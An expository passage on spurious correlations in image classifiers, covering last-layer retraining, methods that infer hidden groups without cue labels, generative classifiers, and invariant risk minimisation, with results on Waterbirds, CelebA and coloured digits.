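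All these methods train the whole network, on the assumption that a network that relies on the background has failed to learn the bird's features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested that assumption in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds with different proportions of matching backgrounds, then tested them on the test-set birds against a plain grey background.

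| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst group, usual test | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5% on the grey test, so the others had learned to recognise the birds almost as well. They made mistakes because they gave more weight to the background than to the bird.

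These networks had already trained on ImageNet photographs, which might explain the result. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a harder picture that determined the label. When the digit always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Yet a new last layer, trained on balanced images, could often classify the harder picture from the same representation. Its accuracy was high when that picture was another digit or a piece of clothing. With cars and trucks, high accuracy required some exceptions in the original training data, though 1% was enough. A network's answers can therefore show extreme simplicity bias even when its representation contains the core cue.

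Deep feature reweighting (DFR) turns this test into a remedy:

1. Train the network in the standard way on all the training photographs.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, and discard the last.
3. Take photographs that the network has not trained on, with equally many from each group, and compute their representations.
4. Train a new last layer on these representations, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

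On Waterbirds, the balanced set has 133 photographs per group. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, and average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. These worst-group results are close to the 91.4% and 88.9% they list for Group DRO, which needs a cue label for every training photograph. Retraining the last layer on the original training photographs works less well, probably because the network has memorised the exceptions among them.

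The method also reduces background reliance in networks trained on ImageNet, but it has less effect on texture bias. Retraining only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet raised shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on those images raises it to 81%. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%. Reweighting existing features has a limited effect when the network learned them largely without needing global shape.

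### Better representations or better last layers?

If a new last layer can match Group DRO, Group DRO may mostly improve the last layer too. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by applying DFR to networks trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, DFR raised the score for standard training from 68.8% to 91.1%, while the score for Group DRO went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no specialised training method beat standard training by more than 1 or 2 points once both had a new last layer.

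The choice of network made a larger difference. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on Waterbirds, and those with better ordinary accuracy also tended to have better worst-group accuracy after DFR. The highest worst-group accuracy was 97.2%, from a large ConvNeXt, a convolutional network first trained on the version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. Convolutional networks and transformers followed the same trend.

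Waterbirds is a poor dataset for studying how networks learn core cues. A ResNet-50 never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with only a new last layer, and ConvNeXt reached 94%. ImageNet, a larger dataset, includes many of the same kinds of bird, so a network pretrained on it already represents the features the task needs. Training on the task's own images helped more on CelebA, and on satellite images and chest X-rays, which look less like ImageNet.

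Results are much weaker without pretraining. In *Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026), a smaller ResNet trained on Waterbirds from scratch correctly classified 67.4% of the birds on mismatched backgrounds. DFR raised this to 73.3% and Group DRO to 76.7%. Last-layer retraining can only use a core cue that the representation already contains, so a developer with unusual images and no suitable pretrained network should expect less from it than the headline results suggest.

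### Cues mixed together in the representation

Even when a representation contains the core cue, the same units may also respond to the spurious one. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, used heatmaps to examine individual units. Their main task was to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. Nearly half the benign photographs show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and no malignant one does. Some units responded to the lesion and others to the patch. A third kind responded to the lesion in photographs without a patch but to the patch when there was one. DFR set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero, but it kept some of these mixed units.

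The accuracies also show how a single headline figure can mislead.

| Group | Standard training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8% for the group that did worst under standard training. After DFR, benign lesions without a patch were the worst group instead, so worst-group accuracy in the usual sense rose only to 77.7%. After retraining, the network also did better on both kinds of lesion when a patch was present. No real photograph of a malignant lesion had a patch, so the researchers added patches by computer for the validation and test sets. The last layer may have learned to tell the added patches from real ones, which would be a new shortcut and could explain the better results on lesions with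 patches.

Average pooling is one source of mixing in convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer produces grids called feature maps, each recording how strongly some pattern appears at each position in the picture. Average pooling replaces each grid with its mean. If one map responds to both a bird's wing and waves, either could make its mean high, and a last layer that receives only the mean has to keep both or drop both.

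Chew and Wang measured the mixing on pictures that combine a vehicle, which determines the label, with a handwritten digit, which is the spurious cue. They swapped in a vehicle from another picture and recorded how much the output changed, then did the same with the digit. The core effect percentage is the vehicle's share of the total change. It was around 50% for whole feature maps but often close to 0% or 100% at single positions, so the cues were still separate in space until pooling merged them.

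Their alternative, deep attention reweighting, replaces the plain mean with a weighted mean. A small attention module uses each picture's feature maps to calculate a weight for each position, so it can give the bird more weight wherever it is. The researchers keep the convolutional layers frozen and train only this module and the last layer on balanced data. The core effect percentage of the network's output was 69.9% after standard training, 81.6% after DFR and 95.2% with the attention module. A network trained on data without the spurious correlation scored 95.6%.

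The gains in accuracy were smaller. Across six datasets, accuracy on the exceptions was 1.2 to 4.0 points higher than with DFR, and Group DRO remained ahead on Waterbirds. On coloured digits, where the spurious colour covers the same pixels as the digit, the attention module did no better than DFR. The black sheep pose the same problem, because attention can separate a sheep from the grass around it but can't select the sheep without also selecting the colour of its fur.

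Sometimes a network loses a useful cue before its last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore train the new classifier on features selected from all the layers, and report higher worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

In *HSFM*, Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026) keep the representation frozen but change the examples used to train the last layer. They start with the representations of a few training photographs, 16 per class for their ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, and find the validation photographs with the highest losses. They train the last layer briefly on these representations and measure its loss on the difficult photographs. Then they work backwards through that training to calculate how each number in the representations should change to reduce that loss. They repeat the cycle to produce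 artificial examples that train the last layer to correct its errors.

The method needs cue labels only to choose its settings. It reached 93.1% on the worst group of Waterbirds, slightly above DFR at 92.3% and Group DRO at 91.4%. When the researchers used an image generator to turn the edited examples back into pictures, waterbirds on water had become waterbirds on land. The procedure had apparently produced examples of the missing group without a specification of which cue was spurious. Like DFR, it depends on a frozen network that already encodes the core cue.

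### Separating two correlated attributes

A more ambitious approach, called disentanglement, is to prevent the mixing during training. The network divides its representation into separate codes, such as one for species and one for fur colour, and a last layer for species uses only the species code. A common way to enforce this separation is to require that the codes be statistically independent, so that knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

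Requiring the codes to be independent fails if the attributes are correlated, even when every photograph has correct labels for both. In the flock, a perfect species code and a perfect fur code would match in 95% of animals, because species and fur do. These codes are not independent, and the network can only make them so by making at least one less accurate. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) prove in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* that if two attributes share any information, independent codes cannot both contain everything about their own attributes.

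The repair is to require independence only among examples that share the same value of one attribute. Among sheep alone, a perfect species code is always "sheep", so it reveals nothing about fur and the requirement holds. If the species code also carried fur colour, it would vary with the fur code among sheep, and the requirement would fail. The condition therefore stops each code from carrying the other attribute, while still allowing species and fur colour to be correlated in the flock. The old condition is I(z₁; z₂) = 0, and the new ones are I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = 0 and I(z₁; z₂ | s₂) = 0, where s₁ and s₂ are the attributes, z₁ and z₂ are their codes, and I is the information that two quantities share.

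Funke and colleagues consider two numbers with a correlation of 0.8. The network receives a noisy version of each, x₁ and x₂, and has to estimate the originals. The table shows the best estimate of the first number under each requirement and how much of the variation in both numbers the estimates explain.

| Requirement | Estimate of the first number | Correlation 0.8, as in training | Correlation 0 |
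|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂ | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Independent codes | 1.07x₁ − 0.46x₂ | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Conditionally independent codes | x₁ | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Without any requirement, the estimate uses x₂ to compensate for the noise in x₁, just as the best predictor for the flock uses fur when shape is uncertain. If the estimate must be independent, it has to subtract so much of x₂ that it does badly everywhere. Under the conditional version of this requirement, each observation is used only to estimate its own number, and the estimate loses 1 point on the training distribution.

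For images, the researchers enforce the condition with a second network. They take photographs that share one attribute value, such as all the sheep in a batch, and make false examples by combining the species code of one photograph with the fur code of another. The second network learns to distinguish real combinations from false ones, while the main network learns to produce codes that make the two indistinguishable. On portraits in which most men smiled and most women did not, the error rate for men who were not smiling was 49% with standard training and 25% with the conditional method, which is still high for a group whose labels were all available.

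Balancing the data first also keeps ordinary independence from conflicting with accuracy, because the attributes are then uncorrelated. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues did this in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023), using the frozen representation of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. They first tried deleting the numbers in the representation that responded mainly to the background. Keeping the 100 most bird-related numbers raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.2% to 67.7%. They then repeated Waterbirds training photographs until all groups were the same size, and learned a linear transformation that divided the representation into a bird part, a background part and a remainder. A classifier that used only the bird part reached 78.7%, or 81.7% when they kept just the 20 directions in which that part varied most.

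They estimated that a similar linear classifier could reach 82.9% with balanced training data, so the separation recovered nearly all of the available gain. Izmailov and colleagues reached 88.2% using DFR on the same kind of frozen network, but they had balanced photographs from outside the training set and a penalty that removed unhelpful features. Separate codes have not yet shown a clear advantage over a balanced last layer for predicting a single label such as "sheep". They are more useful when a system has to predict both attributes, or when fur colour will matter for a later task.

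All these methods discard a correlation because someone has labelled it spurious. Funke and colleagues note that some correlations reflect the lasting structure of the world and ignoring them can lower accuracy. Cue labels make it possible to find the dark sheep and the white bears, but not to determine whether fur colour will predict the species equally well in new images.

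## What helps when nobody has labelled the cue?

Cue labels cost money, and a developer who has never thought about fur colour will not ask anyone to record it. Several methods therefore try to find the dark sheep and white bears from the photographs and species labels alone. Most rely on the order in which networks learn cues. If a network learns the easier cue first, the training photographs it still gets wrong are mainly exceptions to that cue, so its mistakes can replace the missing cue labels. In the invented flock, a network that has learned only the fur rule misclassifies only the 50 dark sheep and 50 white bears.

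### Learning from Failure

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) conclude that a correlated cue does harm only if it is easier to learn than the intended one. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched the digit in 99% of the training pictures, then tested on pictures without that link. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3%, compared with 96.4% after training on uncorrelated pictures. A network trained to name the colour scored 99.97%, so the correlated digit did not mislead it. As the digit network trained, its loss on pictures with matching colours quickly fell to almost zero, while its loss on the exceptions rose at first and fell only later.

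Their method, Learning from Failure (LfF), trains two networks side by side:

1. Train the first network to be biased, using the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives the correct label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. Compared with cross-entropy, this loss multiplies each photograph's influence by p^q, so the photographs that the network already gets right count most.
2. Train the second network with cross-entropy, giving each photograph the weight ℓ_B/(ℓ_B + ℓ_D). Here ℓ_B is the biased network's cross-entropy loss on that photograph and ℓ_D is the second network's.

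Suppose the biased network gives white sheep a 95% chance of being sheep and dark sheep a 5% chance, while the second network still gives both 50%. If q is 0.7, a dark sheep has only 12% of its usual influence on the biased network. The second network trains with a weight of 0.07 on each white sheep and 0.81 on each dark one. The 950 white sheep then have a total weight of about 65 and the 50 dark ones about 41, so the imbalance shrinks from 19:1 to about 1.6:1.

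LfF depends on deliberately biasing the first network. On the coloured digits, LfF raised accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0%, but when the first network was trained with ordinary cross-entropy, accuracy was 49.9%, which is no improvement. A network trained that way also learns something about the digit's shape, so its losses distinguish the exceptions less clearly.

### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a simpler procedure, known as JTT:

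1. Train a network in the standard way, but stop early.
2. List every training photograph that it misclassifies. This list is the error set.
3. Make extra copies of the photographs in the error set.
4. Train a new network on the enlarged collection.

In the flock, 19 copies of each misclassified animal would make all four groups equal in size. The table shows results on Waterbirds.

| Method | Cue labels on training photographs | Worst group | Average |
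|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 72.6% | 97.3% |
| LfF | No | 78.0% | 91.2% |
| JTT | No | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4% | 93.5% |

The first network has to train for the right length of time. JTT did well on Waterbirds when that network made 40 to 60 passes through the data, and worse with fewer or more. A network that trains for too long memorises the exceptions, which then disappear from the error set. Frequent updates to the error set during the second stage also lowered worst-group accuracy, which was 77.1% with an update every 10 passes and 88.6% with one every 50.

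Liu and colleagues then used the cue labels to check which photographs the first network had misclassified. The error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of it. Their figures imply that about half of the set was waterbirds on water, where the background matches the correct label. They suspect that the network missed these birds because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training photographs.

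Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%. Replacing every photograph in the set with a random one from the same group left worst-group accuracy almost unchanged, at 86.0%. The mix of groups therefore matters more than the particular photographs, and some of JTT's improvement probably comes from balancing the two kinds of bird, which doesn't require knowing about backgrounds.

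### Difficult photographs and wrong labels

A network misclassifies blurred photographs, half-hidden animals and mislabelled photographs as well as exceptions to the cue. Nam and colleagues point out that networks learn these exceptions late, and that earlier research had found the same for randomly labelled pictures.

Wrong labels can do considerable damage. If 5% of the labels in the flock are wrong, the fur rule's predictions differ from the labels for 95 correctly labelled exceptions and 95 mislabelled animals with the usual fur for their species. Half the error set is therefore mislabelled, and copying it trains the second network to classify some white sheep as bears.

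Even with correct labels, the error set is only as good as the first network's shortcut. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate the share of errors that come from minority groups. If the cue agrees with the label in a share ρ of the photographs, and the network departs from the cue in a share ε, that share is

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / (ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)).

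With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, minority examples make up 72% of the errors. With ε = 0.10, their share falls to 32%. In the error set that Liu and colleagues examined, the two minority groups made up a little under half.

### Inferring the groups

Some methods try to reconstruct the groups instead of using a single list of errors. GEORGE clusters a standard network's representations of the photographs, on the assumption that white and dark sheep will lie in different regions, and then uses the clusters as the groups in Group DRO. This works only if the network separates the animals by fur colour, and the clusters could equally reflect pose or lighting.

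Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) starts with a trained network and looks for the way of splitting the photographs that makes the network's rule least consistent between the parts. With the sheep and bear photographs, one part would contain the white sheep and dark bears, which the fur rule always gets right, and the other would contain the dark sheep and white bears, which it always gets wrong. A second network is then trained to do well on both parts.

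Correct-N-Contrast (CnC) trains two networks in turn. The second learns to give similar representations to animals of the same species that the first labelled differently, such as a white sheep and a dark one. XRM trains two networks on separate halves of the data to limit the effect of memorisation. Each network then labels the half it has not seen, and XRM treats its confident mistakes there as exceptions to the cue.

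Garg and colleagues report worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 76.2% for GEORGE, 87.3% for EIIL and 88.5% for CnC. They took these figures from earlier papers, and copied figures do not always agree. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists EIIL at 78.7%. A difference of one or two points between methods in such tables therefore means little.

### Cue labels in the validation set

EIIL, JTT, LfF and CnC need no cue labels on the training photographs, but researchers still have to choose settings such as when to stop training the first network. They usually choose the settings that give the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set, and calculating that accuracy requires cue labels on the validation photographs.

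When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5% for JTT and from 78.0% to 44.1% for LfF. On the CelebA portraits, it fell from 81.1% to 40.6% for JTT and from 77.2% to 24.4% for LfF.

Species labels can partly replace cue labels. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) chose settings by accuracy on the worst-performing class, which requires no cue labels. JTT then reached 71.2% on Waterbirds and standard training reached 69.1%, an advantage of about 2 points for JTT, down from 14 in the original comparison.

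JTT still reached 86.9% with only 119 labelled validation photographs, a tenth of the usual number, though it fell to 76.0% when that smaller set was halved. JTT therefore greatly reduces the number of cue labels needed, but the developer still has to know which cue to label.

Labelling one cue does not ensure that a classifier will avoid another. Gourabathina and colleagues tested this on CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of identity groups are spurious cues for toxicity. When they chose settings using labels for only one identity group at a time, JTT's accuracy on the worst-performing of all the groups was about 58%, compared with the 69.3% that the original JTT paper reported using labels for all of them. A developer who labels fur colour but overlooks grass faces the same risk.

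Any method that chooses its settings on the standard Waterbirds validation set benefits from the set's balance of backgrounds, even if it never reads the cue labels. The set includes 133 waterbirds on land, whereas a random sample of the same size from the training collection would include about 14.

### Newer methods

Garg and colleagues propose neural classification trees, which keep the inferred groups as part of the finished classifier. The method works as follows on Waterbirds:

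1. Train a network for a single pass through the data.
2. Split each class into an "easy" branch, which the network labelled correctly, and a "hard" branch, which it did not.
3. Train the network to predict both the class and the branch.
4. Repeat the split if this improves accuracy on the worst inferred group.

The classifier gives a new photograph the class of the highest-scoring branch. Worst-group accuracy rose from 18.6% after the first round to 88.0% in the finished classifier. The "hard landbird" branch received 82.2% of the landbirds on water, and its waterbird counterpart received 74.4% of the waterbirds on land. A developer can therefore see which photographs the classifier treats as exceptions.

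The method uses no cue labels but does use the balanced Waterbirds validation set. Its estimate of worst-group accuracy, based on the inferred groups, tracked the true value closely on Waterbirds (rank correlation 0.87) but less closely on a digit dataset with few 8s (0.43). A model trained the standard way already recognised most of the 8s, so its mistakes gave little information about which images were rare.

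Gourabathina and colleagues' method, MARLA, corrects a network's scores without changing the network. It sets aside a fifth of the training photographs and gives more weight to those for which the network assigns the correct label a low probability. It then finds the few directions in the representation along which the weighted photographs vary most, and adjusts the scores only along them. On the worst group of Waterbirds, MARLA reached 90.1% accuracy without cue labels and 90.7% when cue labels were used to choose its settings. Adjusting the whole last layer without that restriction gave 82.0%. Like last-layer retraining, MARLA cannot recover a core cue that the representation lacks.

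Wang and colleagues report a higher figure for ProME, 93.1%, but it uses cue labels much more directly. Its first stage needs only class labels. It averages the representations in each class to make a prototype, then ranks the photographs by how much closer they are to their own class's prototype than to the other's. It splits the ranking at the median and trains the network to do about equally well on both halves. Only 240 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training photographs are exceptions, so even a perfect ranking would raise their share in the lower half from 5% to only 10%.

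ProME's second stage fits a new last layer to validation photographs, balanced using their cue labels. On Waterbirds, four variants of the first stage scored between 69.0% and 81.2% before this step and between 90.3% and 91.6% after it. Last-layer retraining on top of standard training scores 92.9% in the same paper's comparison, so most of ProME's result on Waterbirds seems to come from the cue labels. The first stage may contribute more elsewhere. On CivilComments, ProME scored 78.7%, compared with 70.1% for last-layer retraining, but the 70.1% comes from another paper with its own protocol.

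### Identifying the cue

To find out what the photographs in an error set or a cluster have in common, a developer can group the network's heatmaps for them. Photographs that the network labels for similar reasons should have similar heatmaps, so a person needs to inspect only a few from each group. Lapuschkin and colleagues used this approach in 2019 and found that a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs.

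ExMap uses such groups in training. It traces each score back through the network to the pixels, clusters the resulting heatmaps, and uses the clusters to balance the data for training a new last layer. Garg and colleagues list it at 92.5% on Waterbirds. They also note that heatmaps reveal little about cues such as colour, which have no separate location. A heatmap that covers a sheep's fleece does not show whether the network responded to its whiteness, curls or outline.

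Captions can give the cue a name. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, had an image-and-text model describe every training photograph, then collected the nouns and adjectives. For each word and class, they compared the classifier's accuracy on photographs with and without that word in the caption:

spuriousness = tanh |ln(accuracy with the word / accuracy without it)|.

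The tanh function keeps the score between 0 and 1. If a classifier labelled 50% of landbirds correctly when the caption mentioned a pool and 95% otherwise, "pool" would score 0.57. The ten highest-scoring words for landbirds in Waterbirds included "pool", "boat", "pond" and "beach". For waterbirds they included "forest", "tree" and "branch", but also "front", "middle" and "photo".

The method groups photographs with similar patterns of scores, then trains the classifier to distinguish the groups within each class, using balanced samples. Zheng and colleagues report 87.3% accuracy on the worst group without cue labels and 88.1% when they used cue labels to select the model.

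A high score shows that accuracy changes with the word, but not whether the word describes a spurious cue. "Horns" could score highly for sheep because the classifier uses horns legitimately, or because photographs showing horns are clearer. Captions also leave out many properties, such as the animal's size in the picture. A person still has to decide whether the network should use the cue, which is easy for a copyright tag but harder for a fleece.

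### Generative classifiers

Another approach is to use a generative classifier, which does not require finding the exceptions. A standard classifier estimates the probability of each label given the photograph, whereas a generative classifier estimates the probability of the photograph given each label, multiplies it by how common the label is, and chooses the label with the highest result. Diffusion classifiers do this for images by choosing the label that lets an image generator remove noise most accurately.

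Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that this objective makes it harder for a model to rely on a shortcut alone. It should reduce gradient starvation, because a generative model has to account for the legs, ears and outline of every sheep. All 1,000 sheep therefore continue to contribute to the gradient, not just the 50 dark ones.

One study trained every model from scratch and chose settings without cue labels. On Waterbirds, the generative classifier scored 79.4% on the worst group, compared with 32.2% for standard training, 32.9% for JTT and 28.9% for LfF. Its average accuracy was also higher than standard training's, at 96.8% against 88.8%. On CelebA, its worst-group lead was much smaller, at 69.4% against 68.9% for training with balanced hair-colour classes. The generative classifiers also had a different architecture from the others,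 so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective.

A model that learns both cues can still rely on the spurious one. In the flock, 95% of sheep and 5% of bears are white, and a perfect generative model would learn those rates. If shape were right only 90% of the time, Bayes' rule would give this model the same log-odds as the best standard predictor, so it would also classify a dark sheep as a bear. Generative modelling should help most when the core cue is reliable but standard training fails to learn it, as with the birds in Waterbirds.

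Diffusion classifiers may still struggle with new kinds of background. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* found that changing a background's colour or texture hurt them far more than it hurt a conventional baseline. This is compatible with the Waterbirds result, because the Waterbirds test set changes which birds appear on which backgrounds but adds no new kinds of background.

### Why some further assumption is necessary

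No method can tell a spurious cue from a core cue using only photographs and class labels, unless it also makes an assumption about how they differ. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show this with two cues that each point to one of two labels. If the cues are an animal's shape and fur, their example looks like this:

| Which cue points to the correct label? | Share of photographs |
|---|---|
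| Both | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Fur only | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Two different histories could have produced this collection, each with half the photographs from one place and half from another:

- Shape is the core cue and is right 75% of the time in both places. Fur is right 80% of the time in the first place and 90% in the second.
- Fur is the core cue and is right 85% of the time in both places. Shape is right 80% of the time in the first place and 70% in the second.

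Without a record of where each photograph came from, the two collections are statistically identical. A training method would produce the same classifier from either one, and that classifier would rely on the wrong cue for at least one of them. Lin and colleagues prove that a similar ambiguity exists for any data that come from the kind of causal process they describe.

They also tested this with coloured digits. In one version, the digit's shape determined the label and its colour was the spurious cue. In the other, the roles were reversed. The table shows accuracy on test pictures where the spurious cue indicated the correct label only 10% of the time.

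| Method | Shape is the core cue | Colour is the core cue |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant training with known environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL ignored colour in both versions, which made it succeed in the first and fail in the second. Only the method that was given each picture's environment did well in both.

These methods may still work on real photographs, but the argument shows that their success depends on an assumption, usually that the network learns the spurious cue first. That is plausible for grass behind sheep, but less so for the texture of a fleece, which can be both easy to learn and part of the animal. Waterbirds and the usual coloured digits cannot test the assumption, because the spurious cue in both is easy to learn by design.

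Instead of relying on an assumption, a developer can, for example, label the cue in a hundred validation photographs. Lin and colleagues suggest using details that people often record anyway, such as the time and place of each photograph.

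## Can photographs from several places show which cue to trust?

Suppose a developer knows which country each photograph comes from. Grass goes with the label "cow" in 90% of the pictures from one country and 80% from another, while a cow's body shape predicts the label equally well in both. The link with grass probably reflects where people happened to take pictures, so the link with body shape is more likely to hold in a third country. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues based a training method on this idea in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They point out that developers usually destroy the information it needs by shuffling the pictures from all sources together before training.

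*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* applies causal reasoning to the Waterbirds dataset. A bird's characteristics determine both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird, so background and label are correlated although neither causes the other. Taking photographs in new places changes the link between background and label but not the link between bird and label.

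Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with three variables, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. The variance of X₁, and of the noise in Y, is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best multiplier for predicting Y from X₁ alone is 1 in both environments. For X₂ alone, it is 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. Standard training on both variables relies mostly on X₂, which is nearly a copy of Y, so the predictions are badly wrong if something sets X₂ to a million. Training for the worst environment, as Group DRO would if each place were a group, does not help, because it amounts to weighting the two environments differently, and the model relies mostly on X₂ however they are weighted.

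Photographs from several places can show which cue to trust only if the spurious cue's correlation with the label differs between those places. Two random halves of one collection have the same correlations, so comparing them can't show which cue is spurious.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation on which one last layer is the best possible in every environment. If Φ is the representation, w the last layer and R^e the average loss in environment e, the ideal version is:

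minimise Σ_e R^e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, such that, for every e, w minimises R^e(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all last layers w̄.

The symbol ∘ means that the last layer, w, is applied to the representation, Φ. Suppose Φ encodes only a cue that is right 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. The best last layer gives this cue a log-odds weight of ln 9 = 2.20 in the first environment and ln 4 = 1.39 in the second. No single w is best in both, so this representation fails the condition.

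The objective has two levels, because each condition is a minimisation problem of its own, and a computer would have to solve them all again whenever Φ changed. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the conditions with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

minimise Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_{w|w=1.0} R^e(w · Φ)‖² ] over Φ.

- Φ is now the whole network, and its output is the final score.
- w is a single number that multiplies every score, and it stays fixed at 1.
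- ∇ is the slope of the loss in environment e as w moves away from 1. If the slope is zero, making all the scores slightly larger or smaller would not lower the loss there.
- λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, the method is standard training.

A network that uses only the varying cue from before has a best overall confidence of 85%, which is too low in the first environment and too high in the second. The slopes are −0.087 and +0.087, and their squares add up to a penalty of 0.015. A second network uses only a cue that is right 75% of the time in both environments. Its confidence of 75% is correct in both, so its penalty is zero, but its total loss is 1.12, compared with 0.85 for the first network. The second network has the lower IRMv1 objective only if λ is above about 19.

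### The coloured-digits experiment

These percentages come from the coloured digits, the dataset with deliberately wrong labels that Pezeshki and colleagues used to study gradient starvation. Arjovsky and colleagues designed it with two training environments. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in both environments and in the test set, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test set.

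| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Standard training on grey pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Perfect use of shape (calculated) | 75% | 75% |

IRM had lower accuracy in training but came within about 6 points of a network given no colour information. But Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, note that the original researchers chose IRM's settings using its accuracy on the test environment, and chose the settings for standard training arbitrarily. In a real application, labelled pictures from the new place aren't available for choosing settings.

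Risk extrapolation (REx) is a simpler variant that trains for equal losses across environments instead of a shared last layer. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) adds β times the variance of the environments' losses to their sum. In the example above, the network that uses the varying cue has a loss of 0.34 in one environment and 0.51 in the other, while the one that uses the stable cue has 0.56 in both, so a large enough β favours the stable cue. REx scored 68.7% on the coloured digits with the same settings, which again depended partly on the test environment.

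REx did better than IRM when the mix of digits or colours also differed between environments. But REx cannot distinguish a place where the network has learned too little from one where the pictures are inherently harder. If one camera takes blurred photographs, making the losses equal may require worse predictions on the sharp photographs from the other cameras.

### How many places are enough?

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied a mathematical model in which core features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, while the relation between spurious features and the label changes with each environment. They prove that when the picture is a linear mixture of these features and the network's representation is also linear, IRM finds the right solution only if there are more environments than spurious features.

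An invented example shows what can go wrong with photographs from too few places. Suppose white fur points to "sheep" with strength 3 in Wales and 1 in Spain, while grass points to it with strength 1 in Wales and 3 in Spain, with equal and independent noise in both cues. Neither cue is stable, but their sum has a strength of 4 in both countries. A last layer that uses the sum can therefore be the best one in both countries, which meets IRM's condition. It also has a lower loss than one that uses shape alone, because it uses more information, so IRM selects it. Adding photographs from a third country where both cues had a strength of 1 would rule it out.

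The coloured digits have only one spurious cue, which may be why two environments were enough. Ordinary photographs differ in vegetation, light, season, camera and much else, and few collections cover more places than they have spurious cues.

For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that many training environments may not help unless they cover nearly all the conditions in which the network will be used. They construct a classifier that uses only core features for pictures resembling those from the training environments, and the rule standard training would learn for all other pictures. Hardly any training pictures fall in the second group, so the IRMv1 penalty is tiny. In a sufficiently different place, almost every picture falls in that group, and if the spurious correlation is reversed there, the classifier gets nearly all of them wrong. REx and similar methods fail on the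 same construction.

This proof shows that the objective permits a bad solution, but not that training finds one. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction depends on environments that barely overlap. Arjovsky and colleagues had said that they could not prove a guarantee for the nonlinear case.

### The gap between the ideal and the practical version

Kamath and colleagues found a problem with practical IRM that remains even with unlimited data and any number of training environments of the same kind. They reduced the coloured digits to two inputs, shape and colour, each of which points to one of the labels. Shape was right 90% of the time, and colour was right 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. They then reversed the colour, so that it was right only 10% of the time, and measured squared loss. Practical IRM had a loss of 0.38, worse than standard training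 at 0.28 and ideal IRM at 0.18.

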